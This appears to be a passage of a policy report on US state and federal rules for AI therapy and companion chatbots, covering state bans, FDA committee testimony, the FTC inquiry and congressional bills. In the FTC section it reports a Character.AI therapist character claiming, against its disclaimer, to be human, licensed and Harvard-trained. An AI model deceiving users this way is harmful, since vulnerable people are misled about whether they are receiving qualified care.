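It is hard to tell how well the Illinois ban has worked. While lawmakers were considering SB 903, the Medical Board of California asked for any studies of the ban's effects and doubted that enough time had passed to judge, according to CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026). Lopopolo's July 2026 comparison gives the maximum fines in Illinois and Nevada but mentions no fine imposed by either state, and searches found no later report of one. States used older laws in the public actions that Lopopolo describes. Besides Pennsylvania's lawsuit, these include an investigation Texas opened in August 2025 into whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI had deceptively marketed themselves as mental health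 tools.

A court could also limit the ban. Rinehart pointed to *Chiles v. Salazar*, a Supreme Court case about whether a state can restrict what counselors say to clients without violating the First Amendment. He thought opponents could draw on the decision to challenge the Illinois limits on AI conversations. The comparison is imperfect because the case concerned the views a counselor may express, while Illinois restricts who or what may provide therapy.

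### The laws of 2026

Five more states passed restrictions in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026).

| State | Enacted in 2026 | Takes effect | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | April 1 | July 1, 2026 | No AI that claims to be a qualified mental health professional |
| Maine | April 13 | July 29, 2026 | No AI therapy without a licensed professional |
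| Colorado | June 3 | August 12, 2026 | No AI therapy chatbots, and limits on therapists' use of AI |
| Vermont | June 17 | June 17, 2026 | No AI that delivers mental health services independently |
| Rhode Island | June 22 | January 1, 2027 | No therapy, offered or advertised, without a licensed professional |

Illinois and Nevada bring the number of states with bans to seven, the same count Ruder (2026) gave in November in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*. The total depends on what counts as a ban. Tennessee prohibits AI that advertises itself as a mental health professional or claims it can act as one, which is similar to the rule against misrepresentation that Wright asked Congress for.

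New laws in Vermont and Colorado leave more room for a well-tested chatbot than Illinois does. Vermont allows AI mental health services in studies that a research ethics board has approved, according to DHInsights' *Mental healthcare is becoming the proving ground for AI regulation* (2026). Colorado lets a therapist use AI to communicate with a client if the therapist, client and AI all interact in real time. Neither exception would help someone having a panic attack at two in the morning, which is the situation Wright has in mind.

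California came close to passing a law with a better exception. The final text of the bill (GovBuddy, *SB 903*, 2026) would have let AI talk with therapy patients without a professional's review if the FDA had approved or cleared it for that use and it complied with medical privacy law. The bill would also have barred companies from advertising companion chatbots as therapy. The telehealth company Teladoc objected to an earlier version because it banned AI from detecting emotions or mental states, even though another California law requires companion chatbots to respond to suicidal thoughts. The final version allowed such detection if a professional reviewed it. Illinois still forbids therapists to let AI detect emotions or mental states.

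SB 903 passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), though Senator Padilla's office gave the Assembly vote as 71–4. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. Neither LegiScan nor GovBuddy gives his reason.

A 2025 California law, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits AI from implying that it is a licensed health professional. But CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) reported that in August a user could reach a chatbot character called "Psychologist" within a few clicks. The character described itself as an expert in "empathy" and "active listening".

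### Rules that reach companion chatbots

Most of the 2026 therapy laws do not close the gap that Wright described, because they too depend largely on whether a company offers or advertises therapy. Companion chatbot laws come closer, because they can apply to a companion on Character.AI even if the company disclaims therapy. *State laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), published by an app maker, counts twelve such laws passed in eleven states by October 2026, which require crisis referrals and disclosure that the chatbot is AI.

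Along with its therapy ban, Rhode Island passed a law that will require chatbot operators to refer users to crisis services as soon as they express suicidal thoughts, and to report each year how often this happens. Wright had asked for similar reporting. California already requires companion chatbot operators to report suicidal ideation to the state. In September 2026 it added independent child safety audits and gave children harmed by violations a right to sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Wright had also asked for independent testing and accountability, though the new California protections apply only to minors.

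General-purpose chatbots are the hardest part of the gap to close. Whether ChatGPT counts as a companion depends on how each state defines the word, and technology companies are trying to influence those definitions. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that the companies want safety rules that exempt some of their key products. If they succeed, a state could require a Character.AI companion to offer a suicidal user a crisis line without requiring the same of a general-purpose chatbot.

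## Why Wright prefers federal rules, and what Washington has done

Wright thinks federal law could do better than a growing number of state laws that mostly don't cover ChatGPT. She briefly explained why in September 2025 interviews with Marketplace and the Associated Press, and made more detailed requests to the FDA that November.

### The case for one set of rules

Wright told Marketplace that a federal approach would bring "some uniformity and greater specificity across the different states", which could lead to better outcomes.

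State rules have kept diverging, as she expected, causing problems for companies and clinicians. *Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026) compares four states and finds that a therapy chatbot legal in Utah would need changes before its maker could offer it in Nevada. Psychologists who treat patients across state lines under PSYPACT, an agreement in effect in 43 jurisdictions, have to follow conflicting AI rules. The Illinois act also does not cover physicians, so a psychologist could be penalized for using an AI tool that a psychiatrist may use with the same patient.

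But a federal law does not guarantee uniformity. Aldhalimi gives the example of mental health parity, the federal requirement that insurers who cover mental health do so on the same terms as physical health. Federal and state regulators share enforcement, and states have applied the rule so differently that access to care is still uneven. A federal law may not be more specific, either. Congress can also write vague laws, and New York's law already specifies how often a companion chatbot must remind users that it is not human. Differences between states also let researchers compare results, while a bad federal rule would affect everyone.

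Wright also doubts the market will produce safe chatbots while platforms depend on keeping people engaged. *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda*, an Associated Press story (Shastri, 2025), reports her view that the kind of chatbot she hopes for could help people before they reach a crisis. "That's not what's on the commercial market currently," Wright said, and she gave this as the reason for federal oversight.

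The panda in the story's title is the chatbot of an app called Earkick. The company first avoided calling it a therapist, then adopted the word after users put it in their reviews, so that the app would show up in searches. In September 2025 the company dropped the term and called the panda a "chatbot for self care." There is no sign that the chatbot worked any differently after these changes. McQue reported that larger companies have sought exemptions from the rules.

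This is a reason for state regulation as well as federal. Expertise is a better reason for federal rules. Aldhalimi notes that state licensing boards may lack the technical knowledge to judge how a clinician uses AI, and the FDA already evaluates medical software.

Wright told the Associated Press that federal agencies could restrict marketing and addictive practices, require companies to disclose that chatbots are not medical providers, and make them report users' suicidal thoughts. These proposals match her other requests. She also suggested legal protection for people who report bad practices, which was not in her House testimony. That protection could matter a great deal, because employees may know about failed safety tests that outsiders have not seen. Wright presented all of these as options and did not say which would need a new law.

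### What she asked the FDA to change

On November 6, 2025, Wright presented her case to the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, which advises the agency but cannot make rules. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the opening that the meeting would cover medical devices and not broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). This excluded the chatbots that worry Wright most. The FDA had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition.

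Her first major request was to close the gap between what makers say their products are for and how people use them. Sneha Dave of the advocacy group Generation Patient offered one way to do this when she asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices because young people already use them for mental health support. Under such a rule, the agency would not have to measure how people use each product, but the rule would also cover a companion that someone uses only to write fantasy stories.

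Wright also asked for stronger evidence before sale and stronger monitoring afterward "for all digital tools in mental health". Monitoring is especially important for chatbots because they keep changing after release. Committee members wanted companies to watch for declining performance and overuse. Two MIT researchers urged the FDA to require companies to open their models to outside testers, who could simulate a crisis without putting a patient at risk.

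But applying the same requirements to every tool would be excessive. A meditation timer doesn't need the same evidence as a chatbot that treats depression, and the head of one small software company told the committee that the cost of FDA review was already a serious obstacle. The committee favored stricter requirements for riskier tools, which would fit Wright's purpose better than her own wording.

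Two speakers raised problems that would remain even then. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, said that evaluating constantly changing systems was nearly impossible, especially for an understaffed agency. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that companies could use FDA authorization as a defense when harmed patients sought compensation. If he is right, stronger FDA review could weaken the accountability that Wright asked Congress for, unless the law kept the right to sue.

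Wright also suggested "a new or inter-agency approach" to judging whether generative AI works as therapy. The FDA looks at medical claims and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at deceptive ones, so a companion chatbot that makes neither can avoid close scrutiny by both. Wright's slides do not assign duties to particular agencies. Aldhalimi proposes that the Department of Health and Human Services lead on health data, the FDA continue to regulate medical devices and the FTC handle consumer protection, with a central office to coordinate them.

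Wright's most practical request was a public list of the products the FDA has cleared and the low-risk ones under enforcement discretion. Someone comparing two apps for anxiety could then see that the FDA had examined the evidence for one but not the other. Some people would probably assume that the FDA had approved every product on the list, so she also wants guidance on what enforcement discretion does and does not mean.

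Such a list would be hard to complete. The FDA doesn't review products under enforcement discretion before sale, so it may not know about all of them unless companies have to register. ChatGPT might not appear on the list, because the FDA has a separate category for software that is not a medical device.

### Are the existing rules enough?

Thomas Hull, a clinical psychologist, spoke for Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, which had stopped accepting new users in Illinois. He told the committee that existing FDA policy handled the main risks of low-risk wellness tools and asked it not to support overly prescriptive new rules. When a committee member asked how the company separated wellness from medical use, Hull replied that Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them and that they must also get professional care.

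Advice to see a therapist is a weak safeguard for the people Hull said the app could help. He argued that unmet need was driving people to generative AI, and people who can't find or afford a therapist can't follow that advice.

Zuckerman called the FDA's distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices flawed. The categories overlap, she said, and a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. For example, a man might download a wellness chatbot because he is sleeping badly after a divorce and, three weeks later, tell it that he wants to die. He now needs a product that can recognize the danger, but the app is still legally classified as a wellness tool.

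Hull's argument works for an app that plays breathing exercises, whose risks barely depend on how the user feels. Zuckerman's is stronger for any product that holds open-ended conversations, including Ash. The committee still wanted to keep the distinction between wellness and medical care but define it more precisely. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members thought the distinction was especially important for children.

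The Government Accountability Office noted that a year after the meeting, the FDA had still not authorized any mental health chatbot.

### What the Therabot trial can support

Wright's example of a better product is Therabot, developed in the lab of Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth. Jacobson told the FDA committee that his team first trained models on peer-support forum posts and psychotherapy transcripts, but the models gave unsafe or ineffective responses. The team then wrote its own training examples, based on cognitive behavioral therapy, and had experts review them.

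In March 2025, the team published its randomized trial of Therabot in people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. According to Shastri, after eight weeks those who used Therabot had meaningfully milder symptoms than those who did not, and they rated it similarly to a human therapist.

The trial is much better evidence than a survey of satisfied users, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the Therabot group would have recovered faster anyway. However, comparing users with people who didn't use Therabot cannot show how much of the benefit came from its method and how much from having something attentive to talk to. The FDA committee wanted future trials to use stronger comparisons than a waiting list. Jacobson himself told the Associated Press that larger studies were needed.

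Human supervision also makes the result harder to apply to a commercial app. During the trial, software flagged signs of a crisis, but a clinical team also reviewed every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary. A company with a million users could hardly afford the same supervision, and the FDA committee suggested that trials might have to show that an autonomous version works as well as a supervised one.

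Jacobson agrees with Wright on human oversight and monitoring after release, but not entirely on how the FDA should regulate these products. Wright had suggested digital therapeutics, which need a prescription or a provider's order, as a model for AI tools. Jacobson warned the committee against rigid rules tied to one diagnosis or limited to prescriptions. Many patients have more than one disorder, and a prescription requires an appointment that some cannot get. This is a serious objection to Wright's model, since she wants these tools partly because care is so hard to reach. The committee, however, considered use without a prescription much riskier, particularly if the chatbot also made the diagnosis.

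### The request to the Federal Trade Commission

The APA also asked the FTC to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists, but its witnesses give different dates for the request. A footnote in Wright's House testimony gives July 15, 2024, while a footnote in Prinstein's (2025) testimony for the APA before a Senate subcommittee on September 16 gives January 12, 2025. Both footnotes cite the same page on the APA's website.

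The letter almost certainly dates from December 2024. Harrison Dupré reports in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots* that two lawsuits against Character.AI, filed in October and December, prompted the letter, so it can't date from July. DeLeon (2025), a former APA president, also gives December 2024 in *AT FIRST I WAS AFRAID, I WAS PETRIFIED* and mentions that Wright had shared the letter. The January date may be when the APA posted its web page.

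In the letter, the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, argued that chatbots posing as licensed professionals fell "squarely within the mission of the FTC". Character.AI replied that each chat carried a disclaimer that the character was not a real person, with an extra warning for characters called "psychologist" or "therapist". Harrison Dupré then asked one of the site's popular therapist characters whether it was human. It contradicted the disclaimer by saying yes, and claimed to have a license and a Harvard degree.

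Evans repeated the warning to an FTC panel in February 2025, The Star reported in *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025). In June, a coalition of other groups filed its own complaint with the FTC and officials in every state, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies* (2025).

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. The commission asked how the companies develop characters, test for harm and make money from users' engagement. Answers to the last question could provide the direct evidence that Wright's claim about the business model lacks.

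The inquiry is narrower than the APA requested, though. The APA had asked for an investigation of deceptive practices, but the FTC focused on minors and used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC's announcement does not mention the APA's letter. FTC studies of this kind often take years to become public, according to DLA Piper (2025), and even a damning report would not require a company to change its chatbot.

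### A federal minimum or an end to state laws

Congress could write federal rules that set a minimum every company must meet and let states like Illinois demand more, or it could use preemption, its power to displace state laws on the same subject.

Suppose Congress required every chatbot to disclose that it is AI and to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. If the law set only a minimum standard, Illinois could keep its therapy ban, and people in states with no chatbot law would gain two protections. If the law also preempted all state rules on chatbots, Illinois would lose its ban, and people there could have less protection than before.

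Nothing Wright said in these statements shows that she supports preemption. She asked Congress for a "robust federal framework" without saying what should happen to state laws, and Prinstein's recommendations to the Senate don't address this either. Her wish for uniformity seems to favor preemption, since a federal minimum would let states keep adding different rules. But she also wants strong protections, and a weak federal law that displaced stronger state ones would reduce them.

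Aldhalimi argues for a federal minimum that states can exceed. She also thinks federal law cannot override the states' authority over professional licensing. If she is right, federal rules could make chatbots more uniform across states, but what therapists may do with AI would still vary from state to state.

Congress considered the opposite approach in 2025, when the House tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years as part of President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Senate removed the provision. A Marketplace reporter, not Wright, cited the attempt as a reason to think federal regulation was unlikely. Searches found no statement from Wright or the American Psychological Association for or against the provision.

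President Trump returned to the issue on December 11, 2025, with an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal priorities. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to go to court. In April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado moved to replace the law with a weaker one. Aldhalimi warns that Utah, New York and Nevada could face similar challenges over their chatbot rules and that other states may become reluctant to regulate.

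That reluctance was not obvious in 2026, when five states, including Colorado, restricted AI therapy after the order. Still, the order does little for Wright's cause, because it threatens state protections without setting federal safety requirements to replace them.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced several chatbot bills, two of which share a name. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the CHATBOT Act, H.R. 7985, in March 2026. It would bar companies from falsely implying, in advertising or a chatbot's responses, that the chatbot holds a medical, legal or financial license or that a licensed professional has checked its answers. The APA endorsed the bill, and Evans praised it in Mullin's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Stop AI Chatbots from Impersonating Doctors, Lawyers* (2026).

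This is close to the ban on misrepresentation that Wright requested in her testimony. Like her request, it might not cover a chatbot that calls itself only a "therapist".

The other CHATBOT Act, which is bipartisan, deals with parental control. According to Protzmann's *AI Chatbot Companions*, it would require family accounts for children under 13 and parental consent for teenagers. Parents could limit screen time, read conversations and control how long the chatbot keeps a child's data in memory. Reading conversations could protect a child in danger, but it could also stop a teenager from confiding in the chatbot about a parent.

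The GUARD Act is stricter. As amended, it would require companies to verify every user's age and keep minors off AI companions. It would also create criminal penalties for chatbots that encourage minors to harm themselves. Wright asked for age-appropriate safeguards, not a ban for everyone under 18, and she has described a shy teenager using a chatbot to practice making friends. Whether the bill would allow that depends on whether the chatbot simulates a continuing relationship, which is part of the bill's definition of a companion.

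H.R. 9619, the People-First Chatbot Act, covers more of Wright's requests than the other bills do. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced it on July 9, 2026. It would require companies to design chatbots to reduce the risk of suicide, compulsive use and emotional dependence, and it would ban targeted advertising based on users' personal data. People injured by a chatbot would gain a new right to sue in federal court. Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026) adds that the bill expressly protects state laws, so it would set a minimum standard. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, helped draft the model legislation behind the bill, so it is not a neutral source on the bill's merits.

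These bills focus on deception, children and product design, which makes them more likely than FDA rules to apply to ChatGPT. As their sponsors and Protzmann describe them, none would create the public list or the inter-agency review that Wright requested from the FDA. They also would not show whether a chatbot sold as emotional support helps anyone.

The House and Senate have also disagreed over how strict to be. In summer 2026, a Senate committee advanced four child safety proposals on addictive design and AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless". Another bipartisan Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, would set up a federal framework for chatbots and children, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm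 sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

A broader Senate draft would bring preemption back. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models. Illinois's therapy ban could survive if the final text treated it as a licensing law rather than an AI law. Searches found no federal chatbot law enacted by December 2026.
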